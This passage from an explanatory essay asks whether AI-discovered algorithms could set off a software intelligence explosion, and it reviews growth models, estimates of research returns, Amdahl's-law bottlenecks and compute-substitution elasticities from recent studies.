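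Lower bounds don't rule out every route to faster AI. Nobody has proved a comparable lower bound for 3-SAT, so a practical algorithm for it remains possible in principle. Aaronson expects AI to find more shocking algorithms, including some that break cryptographic systems now in use, as well as lower bounds.

People can also often change the problem. In the same week, OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture by constructing many-dimensional solids on which some corners are extremely far apart if one travels only along the edges. The textbook simplex algorithm travels along the edges, so no version of it can always finish in polynomial time. Huiberts points out that real solvers change the limits of a problem very slightly before solving it. Huiberts and others had already proved that simplex methods that do this run in polynomial time. An AI system estimated for Huiberts that the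 smallest solid in OpenAI's construction has 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions, so the result would be unlikely to affect solver users even without these changes.

AI companies have similar freedom because a neural network doesn't need exact products. Developers already save computation by rounding numbers heavily or by using only part of the network for each word. The lower bound on exact matrix multiplication doesn't apply to either method. It rules out only one kind of endless speedup, so improvements to the design and training of networks have to be judged separately.

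### Smaller speedups that people use

AI has also found algorithms with much smaller asymptotic gains, or none, that do save time on real machines. In 2022 Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor, which treated the search for multiplication recipes as a game, multiplied 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications where Strassen's method needs 49. That recipe works only in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, so it doesn't help with neural networks. In 2023 DeepMind's AlphaDev found shorter machine code for sorting lists of a few items. A standard library for the C++ programming language adopted the code, but the saving on long lists was under 2%.

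Their successor, AlphaEvolve (2025), uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests the results automatically and builds on the best ones. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) notes that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to train a large language model by 1%. According to Google DeepMind, the saving came from a kernel, a low-level routine for multiplying matrices, that AlphaEvolve had made 23% faster. The model was a version of Gemini, and AlphaEvolve also ran on Gemini models.

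This is a small but complete example of the loop in the fast-algorithm argument: an AI system found a faster algorithm, and the company used it to train the next AI system. But with gains of this size, halving training time would take 69 such discoveries. Matching the usual estimates of yearly progress in efficiency, a factor of 1.5 to 3, would take between 40 and 110 a year.

AlphaEvolve has also contributed to theory. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026) cites an August 2026 paper by Balog that used AlphaEvolve to improve the bound on the exponent of matrix multiplication. OpenAI's bound surpassed Balog's within two months.

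The most impressive usable speedups of 2026 are probably those in Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026). An internal Claude model worked on more than 30 open-source AI models that scientists use to predict and design proteins and other biological molecules. In just under four weeks, it made them about four times faster on average. It also reduced their memory use, so a single machine can now handle systems of more than 10,000 components. A few weeks or months earlier, Claude Mythos 5.1 had made seven such models at most 2.5 times faster.

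The speedup can save users of these models money. In an earlier project, Anthropic let Claude spend up to $10,000 on computing for each protein target, enough for about 2,500 hours on a high-end chip. If all of that went to running the models, a fourfold speedup would cut the maximum to $2,500.

A fourfold speedup in running AI models is much closer to what an intelligence explosion would require than a new exponent for 3-SAT. If Claude could speed itself up as much, Anthropic could run four times as many copies on its existing chips. But the gain would probably be smaller, because university groups with little money to spend on tuning wrote many of the biology models, whereas AI companies have employed large teams for years to speed up their own. AlphaEvolve's 1% gain may be more typical for heavily tuned code. A second fourfold gain on the same biology models would presumably be harder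 to find than the first, because the obvious waste is gone.

### Evidence about AI's research ability

The fast algorithms discovered in autumn 2026 did not trigger an intelligence explosion. The first premise of the argument held, since several large asymptotic speedups arrived suddenly. The second premise, that the speedups apply to the computations AI runs on, was false because the algorithms either solved a problem that AI developers don't have or worked only on inputs that will never occur in practice.

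Two months is a short time to judge by, and Gallager's codes were impractical for 36 years. Follow-up work is much faster now. Majdoddin's improvements came within days, and Pass needed four weeks to turn OpenAI's abstract proof into an explicit algorithm. Such work might eventually produce a usable method for multiplying matrices, but Majdoddin's results make it very unlikely that the present 3-SAT algorithms will lead to a usable one.

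The discoveries look more important as evidence of what AI can do. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The model produced 14 million tokens, or roughly ten million words. Even at $100 per million tokens, that would cost $1,400, though the figure may leave out failed attempts. ETH had stood for 27 years, and many theorists had relied on it. Aaronson's wife had worked on the spanning-tree problem for about two years.

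An AI system that can do this has some of the abilities of a very good researcher, and at least some of those abilities are probably useful for improving AI. On this view, it hardly matters that the 3-SAT algorithm is useless, because the same system could soon work on training methods or chip design.

Theorems are an unusually favourable case because the proof checker Lean can confirm a finished proof without any experiment, so a model can try many ideas and easily discard the wrong ones. The usable speedups are also easy to check, because one can run the new code, time it and compare its output with that of the old code. Much of AI research is harder to check because it depends on large training runs. The results of autumn 2026 are therefore strong evidence that AI can speed up its own kernels and other software with an automatic test, but weaker evidence that it can find a new architecture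 as important as the Transformer.

Aaronson remarked that the week felt like the start of a singularity, perhaps only for hard mathematics. In the same post, he mentions a new AI-assisted result about quantum proofs that would have been one of the year's best in complexity theory as recently as 2025. By late November 2026, he had to remind himself that it had happened.

Even in mathematics, though, better AI models caused the acceleration. Those models led to the new algorithms, but there is no sign that the new algorithms have led to better models. AlphaEvolve's kernel is a case where an algorithm found by AI did help train AI models, and it reduced Gemini's training time by 1%.

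## Growth models: when one speedup starts a self-sustaining loop

AlphaEvolve's 1% saving was much too small to show whether such gains could become self-sustaining. Economists and AI researchers use growth models to work out what would happen after a larger gain if AI systems did all the AI research. Most of these models adapt economist Charles Jones's 1995 equation for technological progress in a whole economy.

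### The growth equation

Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much research work it gets out of one chip. Ȧ ("A-dot") is the amount by which A increases per year. Jones's equation is

Ȧ = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The other two symbols do most of the work:

- λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. In practice they duplicate some of one another's work, so economists usually assume that λ is lower. With λ = 0.6, doubling the researchers makes progress about 1.5 times faster.
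- β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see in the growth rate, which is progress as a proportion of the current level: Ȧ/A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β). With β = 0.5, software that is four times better grows only half as fast, given the same researchers.

If the amount of labour never changed, growth would always slow down. Jones argued that growth in the real economy stayed steady because the number of researchers kept rising.

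AI could supply that rise by itself. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative sets out the usual way to include this. If C is the number of chips and AI systems do all the research, then L = CA, because better software gets more labour out of the same chips. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

Ȧ = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and a growth rate of δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β).

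As software improves, the growth rate rises if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research, so progress accelerates only if r is greater than 1. (Ord's paper uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β.)

One can also think of r as the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives the example of AI systems that write research papers and take two months for their first doubling of efficiency. If every doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, r is about 1.7, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. If every doubling takes three times as many papers, r is about 0.6, and the next doublings take 3 months, 4.5 months and so on.

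The equation L = CA assumes that twice as many AI workers do twice as much work and that no task still needs a person. Tadepalli's model drops the second assumption, so AI must also take over the remaining tasks quickly enough for the loop to sustain itself.

### What a tenfold speedup would do

Suppose software is growing at a rate of 1 per year, which multiplies A by about 2.7 in the first year and is close to the historical estimate by Ho and colleagues. Suppose also that β is 0.5, and that someone then discovers an algorithm that lets every chip do ten times as much AI work without making the next ideas harder to find. This has the same effect as having ten times as many chips, so it immediately multiplies the growth rate by 10^λ.

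If λ is 0.4, r is 0.8 and growth becomes 2.5 times faster. If λ is 0.6, r is 1.2 and growth becomes 4 times faster. What happens next follows from solving the equation. If g is the growth rate at the start, then after t years it is

g / (1 − (λ − β) · g · t)

The table shows this growth rate with and without the discovery.

| Years later | r = 0.8, no discovery | r = 0.8, tenfold speedup | r = 1.2, no discovery | r = 1.2, tenfold speedup |
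|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 20 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.0 | Already infinite |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Infinite | Already infinite |

With r at 0.8, the extra growth fades. After six years the growth rate is back to 1, and it keeps falling towards the rate it would have had without the discovery. The boost still matters, because after those six years software is 10,000 times better than at the start, compared with about 110 times without the discovery.

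With r at 1.2, the growth rate becomes infinite when (λ − β) · g · t reaches 1. This takes 10 years without the discovery and 2.5 years with it, because the discovery raises g to 4. The loop was already sustaining itself, so the discovery only brought the date forward.

A single discovery therefore changes the timing of an explosion, but r determines whether one happens. With r at 0.8, a thousandfold speedup would make growth 16 times faster at first, but even that boost would fade. With r at 1.2, a 1% gain like AlphaEvolve's would make the model reach infinity about three weeks sooner.

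The result is different if researchers would have made the discovery later anyway. Its tenfold gain is then a jump in A, which also uses up easy ideas, so the growth rate is multiplied by 10^(λ−β) instead of 10^λ. The growth rate falls by 21% if r is 0.8 and rises by only 26% if r is 1.2. In the second case, the model reaches infinity in 7.9 years instead of 10, because the jump skips the roughly two years that ordinary research would have needed to make the same gain.

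Real discoveries probably fall between these cases. A practical new method of matrix multiplication would act like extra chips, because it would leave most ideas about training untouched. A better network design would act more like a jump in A, because researchers would have one fewer design left to find.

A discovery could also change r by opening up a new supply of easy ideas, an effect that a model with constant exponents leaves out. Karmarkar's algorithm had a similar effect on linear programming, though it eventually ran out.

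Progress can still be fast if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which AI has just taken over AI research and software is doubling every month. If r is 0.7 and we ignore duplicated work, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. The first five take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in under a year. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and the fifth takes less than five days.

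### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from the period when people did the research. If software and research labour have both grown at steady rates, L^λ · A^(−β) must have stayed constant, so λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of software. This makes r the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of labour.

For example, Tadepalli pools several estimates of efficiency growth and gets 0.92 per year. Staff at leading AI companies have grown at about 0.86 per year, so r is 0.92/0.86, or about 1.07. (These are continuous rates, like the 1 per year above.)

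The estimate of r therefore depends on which estimate of efficiency growth is used. With the same growth in staff, Patel and Han's gain of 1.6 times a year would give an r of about 0.5. The 2.7 times a year from Ho and colleagues would give 1.2, and Epoch AI's best guess of ten times a year would give 2.7.

Most other estimates rely on counts of papers or their authors. Eth and Davidson report several that Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho made in 2024. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) applies a similar method to three fields of AI. The table also includes two ranges based largely on judgement, one from Eth and Davidson and one from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, 2025).

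| Source | Evidence | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.5 |
| Eth and Davidson | Judgement, with chips held fixed | None given | 0.5–2 |
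| Davidson and Houlden | Judgement, starting from computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but nearly all the ranges include values below it.

A high r is not enough for an explosion. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho got 3.5 for SAT solvers, and Davidson has estimated about 5 to 7 for computer chips, though those figures may be too high. Neither field exploded, because better SAT solvers and faster chips did not replace the people improving them, so L was never equal to CA.

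Eth and Davidson also tried to estimate r for algorithms in general. They divided the median improvement of 28% a year in Sherry and Thompson's survey by the roughly 7% yearly growth in programmers and computer science graduates, which gives 4. They advise treating this estimate with great caution, and I agree, because the 28% applies to inputs of a billion items. For inputs of a thousand items, the median is 6%, which would put r below 1.

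Ho and Whitfill point out that the AI estimates have problems too, because papers on language are a poor measure of the research that improved language models. The Transformer, for instance, relies on a technique inspired by work in computer vision. Counting researchers in neighbouring fields and universities would probably show slower growth in research effort and raise the estimate of r.

Growth in computing power is a more serious problem. Researchers had more chips for experiments every year, so some of the progress that these estimates credit to labour must have come from the chips. Ho and Whitfill therefore included computing in an estimate for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's spending on computing grew at about 1.3 per year and its staff at 0.85, while efficiency grew at about 1.1. They give computing two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research costs. Total research effort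 grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15 per year, so r is just below 1.

Even that figure assumes that chips and labour increase together, but in a software intelligence explosion only labour would increase. With the same weights, doubling labour alone raises total research effort by a factor of only 2^(1/3), or 1.26. Ho and Whitfill conclude that all their estimates should be divided by about three, which lowers the 1.9 for language models to about 0.6 and puts every estimate below 1.

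This correction could be too large. It uses a share of spending to measure how much research depends on chips, and AI researchers might learn to get more out of small experiments. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) add that most estimates leave out improvements made after the initial training. They also suggest that more capable AI might be worth more than extra copies, since a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. Both points would raise r. Current evidence does not show whether r is above or below 1.

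### How fast progress could become

Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, used Ho and Whitfill's figures to project what would happen once AI research is fully automated. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. After about 8.5 doublings, progress would be ten times faster than today. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, reaching that point would take about 17 months.

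The projection assumes that r stays the same and that nothing else becomes a bottleneck. It also uses a surprisingly high λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, when one would expect duplicated work to make it less than twice as fast. If λ were 0.6 and r were still 1.4, reaching a tenfold pace would take about three years, so people who agree on r can still disagree by years about the speed of an explosion.

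Davidson and Houlden built a more detailed simulation, which also starts at the moment AI can do all AI research. Their central estimate of r, 1.2, is close to their initial value of 1.4 only because several large adjustments nearly cancel out.

| Step | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Published estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Count the extra ability that efficient training makes possible | 2.8 |
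| Add improvements made after the initial training | 4 |
| Stop the growth in chips for experiments | 3 |
| Stop the growth in the scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Allow for easy ideas used up before full automation | 1.2 |

Most of these steps are educated guesses. For example, r falls by only a quarter here when the supply of chips for experiments stops growing, whereas Ho and Whitfill would divide it by three. With their correction at that step and the later corrections applied in proportion, the final figure would be about 0.5.

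The simulation has three other inputs. Davidson and Houlden assume that full automation at first makes software progress between 2 and 32 times faster, with a median of 8. They assume that software can then become between a million and 10¹⁶ times more efficient before it reaches a limit, and they reduce r steadily to zero along the way. The last input, p, is the number of times that the pace of progress doubles when the amount of AI labour doubles. Its median is 0.3. From one doubling of software to the next, the time needed is multiplied by

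2^(p · (1/r − 1))

By one estimate, software has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold boost cuts this to about 11 days. With r at 1.2 and p at 0.3, the next doubling takes only 3.4% less time. After a sixth of the doublings possible before software reaches its limit, r has fallen to 1 and progress starts to slow. In this median case, nearly all the speed comes from the initial boost rather than the feedback loop.

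Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times, drawing each input from its range. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so three years of overall progress equals six years of software progress.

| AI progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% of runs | 41% of runs |
| At least 10 years | 18% of runs | 12% of runs |

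They conclude that AI progress over a year could easily be more than three times faster and might be more than ten times faster, but would not be 30 times faster without a major change in how AI works. They don't put much faith in the exact numbers, and the distance to the limit is especially uncertain. They estimate it partly by comparing an AI system trained with 10²⁸ operations to a human brain, which may use about 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning, and partly by guessing how much better than the brain a learning system could be.

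The same assumptions give a rough estimate of how much a fast algorithm would speed up progress. In Davidson and Houlden's example, automation replaces every human researcher with 30 AI systems that each think 30 times faster. This is 900 times as much labour, but in their simple model it makes progress only 15 times faster. Faster thinking contributes more than extra copies (a factor of 5.5 versus 2.8) because it doesn't make researchers get in one another's way. By the same formulas, a tenfold speedup would make progress about twice as fast if a company used it to run more copies, and about three times as fast if the company ran the same copies faster.

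### When growth reaches infinity

With r above 1, the growth equation predicts a mathematical singularity. Ord shows that this prediction depends on the assumption that progress is proportional to a fixed power of A. In his more general version, progress is any function of the current level, Ȧ = f(A). Each small increase dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is

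t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If this integral is finite and f(A) stays positive as A grows, A becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord calls this the blow-up condition.

| f(A) | Growth over time | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| A^0.9 (r = 0.8 in the example) | Roughly t¹⁰ | No |
| A | Exponential | No |
| A · log A | Double exponential | No |
| A^1.1 (r = 1.2 in the example) | Hyperbolic | Yes |

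Double exponential growth is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity. If Ȧ = A · log A (with natural logarithms) and A starts at 10, it reaches about 520 after one year, 24 million after two and 10²⁰ after three. Ord thinks such growth is possible, for example if every AI researcher becomes slightly more productive as the number of researchers grows. But he says even weak diminishing returns could prevent it.

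The blow-up condition depends on how f(A) behaves as A grows without limit, so measurements over a few years can't establish that it holds. Ord treats returns above 1 as only limited evidence for a singularity. Accelerating growth doesn't prove that one is coming either. If AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, progress would become extremely fast but would never become infinite in a finite time.

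Infinity may also mean less than it seems. Suppose A is the average time an AI system works on one kind of task before it makes a mistake. A would become infinite if the system stopped making mistakes on that kind of task. This would be impressive but not paradoxical, and the system could still be bad at everything else.

### Why the time per round matters

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain immediately helped produce the next. Real AI development happens in rounds, and Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

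Suppose f(A) is A² and A starts at 1. If improvement is continuous and we measure time in generations, A becomes infinite after one generation. If the gain arrives only at the end of each generation, A goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. When each generation takes a fixed time, A stays finite however large the gains are, because only finitely many generations pass before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

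A mathematical singularity needs infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the generation time must approach zero fast enough to keep the total finite. Halving the length of each round does this, as in the old thought experiment about computer speed. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on also approach zero, but their total grows without limit. If the rounds shrink fast enough, even adding the same amount to A each time produces a singularity.

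Fast algorithms can also shorten the rounds, an effect the growth equation leaves out. According to Chan and colleagues, the largest training runs can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson suggest that a company whose training became 30 times more efficient could split the gain, training a system with ten times as much effective computation in 20 days instead of 60. When Davidson and Houlden put part of each gain into shorter training in their simulation, their results hardly changed.

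No series of algorithms is likely to reduce the generation time to zero, since engineers or AI systems still have to run experiments and check the results. Ord expects growth to speed up while the rounds get shorter, then settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off as AI approaches some limit. That could still be an intelligence explosion. If every round doubled A, six-month rounds would make software 4 times better in a year, while two-week rounds would make it 67 million times better, provided that many doublings were left to find.

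## Why speeding up one part of AI research may not be enough

The simplest growth models apply once AI can do all AI research. Until then, a fast algorithm speeds up only part of the work, and the rest limits the total gain. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the size of that limit. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

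1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and researchers spend 30 of them writing code. If an AI system wrote the code instantly, the project would still take 70 days, so it would be 1.43 times faster. If AI did 90 days of the work ten times faster, that part would take 9 days and the rest would take 10, so the project would be 5.3 times faster. The project could never be more than ten times faster, however fast AI did those 90 days of work.

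AlphaEvolve made a kernel used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This implies that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of that time, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5%.

Charles Jones, the economist behind the growth equation, calls the slow steps weak links. His example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) is that computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

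Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of work stays the same. But if coding took no time, researchers might choose projects that need more code and less of everything else. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution. At 0, inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, and Amdahl's law holds exactly. Between 0 and 1, adding more of one input raises output up to a ceiling, which disappears at 1 or above. Much of the disagreement about a software intelligence explosion is about the value of this number.

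### Efficiency and capability

Most growth models assume that enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one, which Tadepalli finds implausible for AI research. Tadepalli's model therefore splits AI progress into efficiency, the amount of research work a chip does on tasks AI can already do, and capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all. The numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed.

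Let L be the number of human researchers, X the amount of AI labour (measured in human researchers) and α the share of tasks AI can do. Total research output can never exceed either of these limits:

- L + X
- L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. Nobody has estimated it for AI research, so Tadepalli borrows a value of 0.61 from another model of automation. If σ were 0, the second limit would be L/(1 − α), which is what Amdahl's law gives when one part of the work takes no time.

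The table shows what Tadepalli's formula gives for total research output, as a multiple of what the human staff could do alone.

| AI labour per human researcher | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% of tasks | 99% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 10,000 | 5.9 | 320 | 7,800 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 370 | 130,000 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, the half left to humans soon limits output, and even unlimited AI labour raises it less than sixfold. Making AI more capable without adding AI labour isn't enough either. A company with ten AI workers per human gains almost nothing when the share of tasks AI can do rises from 90% to 99%, because it has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks.

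Now suppose someone finds an algorithm that makes AI run ten times faster, which raises AI labour from 10 to 100 per human. Research output rises by 28% if AI can do half the tasks, and about sixfold if it can do 90% of them. The value of a fast algorithm therefore depends heavily on how much of the research AI can already do.

AI companies may soon have plenty of AI labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10¹³ tokens (word fragments) a day, and that an AI system needs about 500,000 to do a day of a researcher's work. That is enough for the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if AI systems with expert research skills cost no more to run than today's. A company with 2,000 human researchers would have 10,000 AI workers for each human. In the table, a workforce of this size produces less than a sixfold gain if it can do only half the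 job.

In Tadepalli's model, progress keeps accelerating only if two numbers both exceed 1. One is efficiency returns, which is r from the growth models applied to the cost of running AI. The other is capability returns, which is how many times the second limit doubles when cumulative research doubles. In the long run, the smaller number determines whether progress speeds up or slows down.

In this model, an explosion can happen without full automation. People always keep some of the tasks, but their share only has to shrink fast enough.

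### What recent data imply

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency returns, r, are 1.07. Capability returns are harder to estimate because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli's method starts from the time horizon, a measure by the nonprofit evaluator METR. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

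1. The time horizon of the best AI systems has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a continuous growth rate of 1.93 per year. Tadepalli credits 46% of this to better software and the rest to larger training runs.
2. The lengths of METR's test tasks suggest that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. If people were doing half the work, two doublings would cut their share to 20% and then 8%.
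3. Counting only software improvements, the human share shrinks at a rate of about 1.16 per year. Dividing by 0.86, the growth rate of research staff, gives 1.35.
4. Dividing again by 1 − σ, or 0.39, gives capability returns of 3.45 before rounding.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range of plausible values.

| | Central estimate | 95% range | Simulations above 1 |
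|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

The 49% figure is the share of simulations in which both conditions held, and it depends on ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

A more reliable result is that efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together. None of the simulations produced an explosion when efficiency progress was in the slowest fifth of its range, compared with 85% when it was in the fastest fifth.

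The capability estimate of 3.45 is uncertain. The median in the simulations was only 2.01, because several of the central inputs are near the favourable end of their ranges. Step 2 relies on just 15 tasks that take people more than four hours, and the longest takes 18.5 hours. If Tadepalli had fitted the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour, each doubling of the time horizon would automate only 30% of the remaining work.

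The method also measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. A researcher may need only ten minutes to decide which experiment should get a thousand chips, but an AI that can complete ten-minute programming tasks won't necessarily make that decision well. Unlike the decisions in Jones's example, METR's tasks are scored automatically, have a clear goal and require little outside context.

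But the time horizon may be growing faster than Tadepalli assumed. Chan and colleagues estimate that it has doubled about every three months since 2024, which would raise capability returns to about 5 if the other inputs stayed the same.

### Can automation outrun the weak links?

Amdahl's law gives a fixed limit only if the slow part of the work stays slow. With Tadepalli's central values, every doubling of the time horizon multiplies the second limit by about ten. If people are doing half the tasks, the limit is 5.9 times their unaided output. It rises to about 60 times after one doubling and about 620 times after two. Even if σ were 0, so that Amdahl's law held exactly, capability returns would be 1.35 (the figure from step 3), which is still above 1, though not by much given the quality of the data.

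Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for the whole economy in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In one of their simulations, AI takes over all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and a mathematical singularity follows within six years. Their model includes hardware, and higher output pays for more research, so software alone does not drive this explosion.

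Jones concludes more cautiously from weak links that growth will not accelerate until AI has taken over the vast majority of them, which delays the large gains. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds that, historically, machines' productivity on individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines, but some tasks always remain with people.

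These findings are compatible. Growth can accelerate if the last weak links disappear quickly, but probably not if a few of them last for decades. The history of the whole economy is an imperfect guide to AI research, which takes place mostly on computers and involves no nursing or construction. But the remaining tasks may be harder to automate than the ones AI has already taken over, since companies presumably automated the easiest ones first.

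### Experiments and the supply of chips

Tadepalli's model includes only the chips that run AI workers, but testing ideas also takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing for experiments and similar work, and 10% for the final training of released models.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the sceptic's case before replying to it. Researchers have to run experiments to find out what works. A huge AI workforce could make better use of the available chips, but would eventually run out of ways to do so. Because ideas get harder to find, each further gain would then take more experiments, and progress would slow.

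Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily researchers can substitute for computing, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies buy much more computing per employee when it gets cheaper relative to wages, researchers and computing are probably good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu made this calculation in two ways and got opposite results.

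In the first version, the input that matters is the total amount of computing used for research. The price of computing fell sharply relative to wages, and companies shifted so much of their spending to it that the estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58. If that estimate is right, computing and researchers are good substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion.

In the second version, the input that matters is the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. As those runs grew, each experiment needed more computing, so its price rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, as one would expect if researchers could not do without them. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

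An elasticity near zero would make a software intelligence explosion unlikely. Without more chips, extra AI researchers would soon add nothing, so progress could accelerate only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, partly because a fixed team of people could then cause an explosion without any help from AI.

They don't say which version is right. The first version uses better data. But if total computing were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the answer, and doing so changed it completely.

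The data have serious weaknesses. Whitfill and Wu had only one report of the ratio of research computing to training computing, which put it at 1 to 3 at OpenAI in 2024, and they assumed the same ratio for every company and year. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite implies a ratio closer to 9 to 1, although the two sources may define research computing differently. If the true ratio stayed constant, using the wrong one would not affect the elasticities, but if it changed, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

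Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in all their checks. But when they calculated the price of computing differently, the first elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below 1, so even the more optimistic version may imply a ceiling.

Forethought calculates how much faster, at most, AI software could improve with unlimited AI labour and today's chips. The calculation gives labour and computing equal weight.

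| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speedup |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | No limit |

Researchers at Epoch AI used an elasticity of 0.7, from a study of US manufacturing, to argue that a software explosion would soon stall. Forethought replies that factories are a poor comparison because they have no equivalent to running a smaller experiment. The manufacturing studies also cover only about twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas AI could multiply research labour by thousands or millions.

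The limit this formula gives is also reliable only if companies already have about the right balance of researchers and chips, because the formula measures it from a company's starting point. At an elasticity of 0.71, a company with today's chips and only one researcher would get the same sixfold limit, although hiring a thousand people would surely help it by more than that.

Forethought also replies that if algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at the same level of AI performance. Whitfill and Wu would answer that the same improvement also makes the largest training runs more effective, so the number of experiments the company can run at the new frontier stays the same.

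Forethought responds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's total supply of AI computing over the past ten years. The world could therefore run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, but algorithmic progress did not slow. This is good evidence against an elasticity of exactly zero, but weaker evidence for a high one. The leading companies may have acquired a growing share of the world's chips, so the number of experiments they could run may have fallen less than the global total.

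Better researchers might also need fewer experiments. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but estimates from manufacturing don't cover this effect.

Forethought thinks that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1, in which case the supply of chips would matter mainly in the later stages of an explosion. It gives a 10–40% chance that effective training computation could grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. Cunningham and colleagues suggest testing the elasticity directly by having companies give teams random amounts of research labour and experimental computing. An easier option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or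 both.

### Long training runs

Training time is another limit, since a leading training run takes about three months. Suppose a company takes 12 months to develop a model, with nine months of research followed by three of training. By Amdahl's law, even instantaneous research would make the cycle only four times faster.

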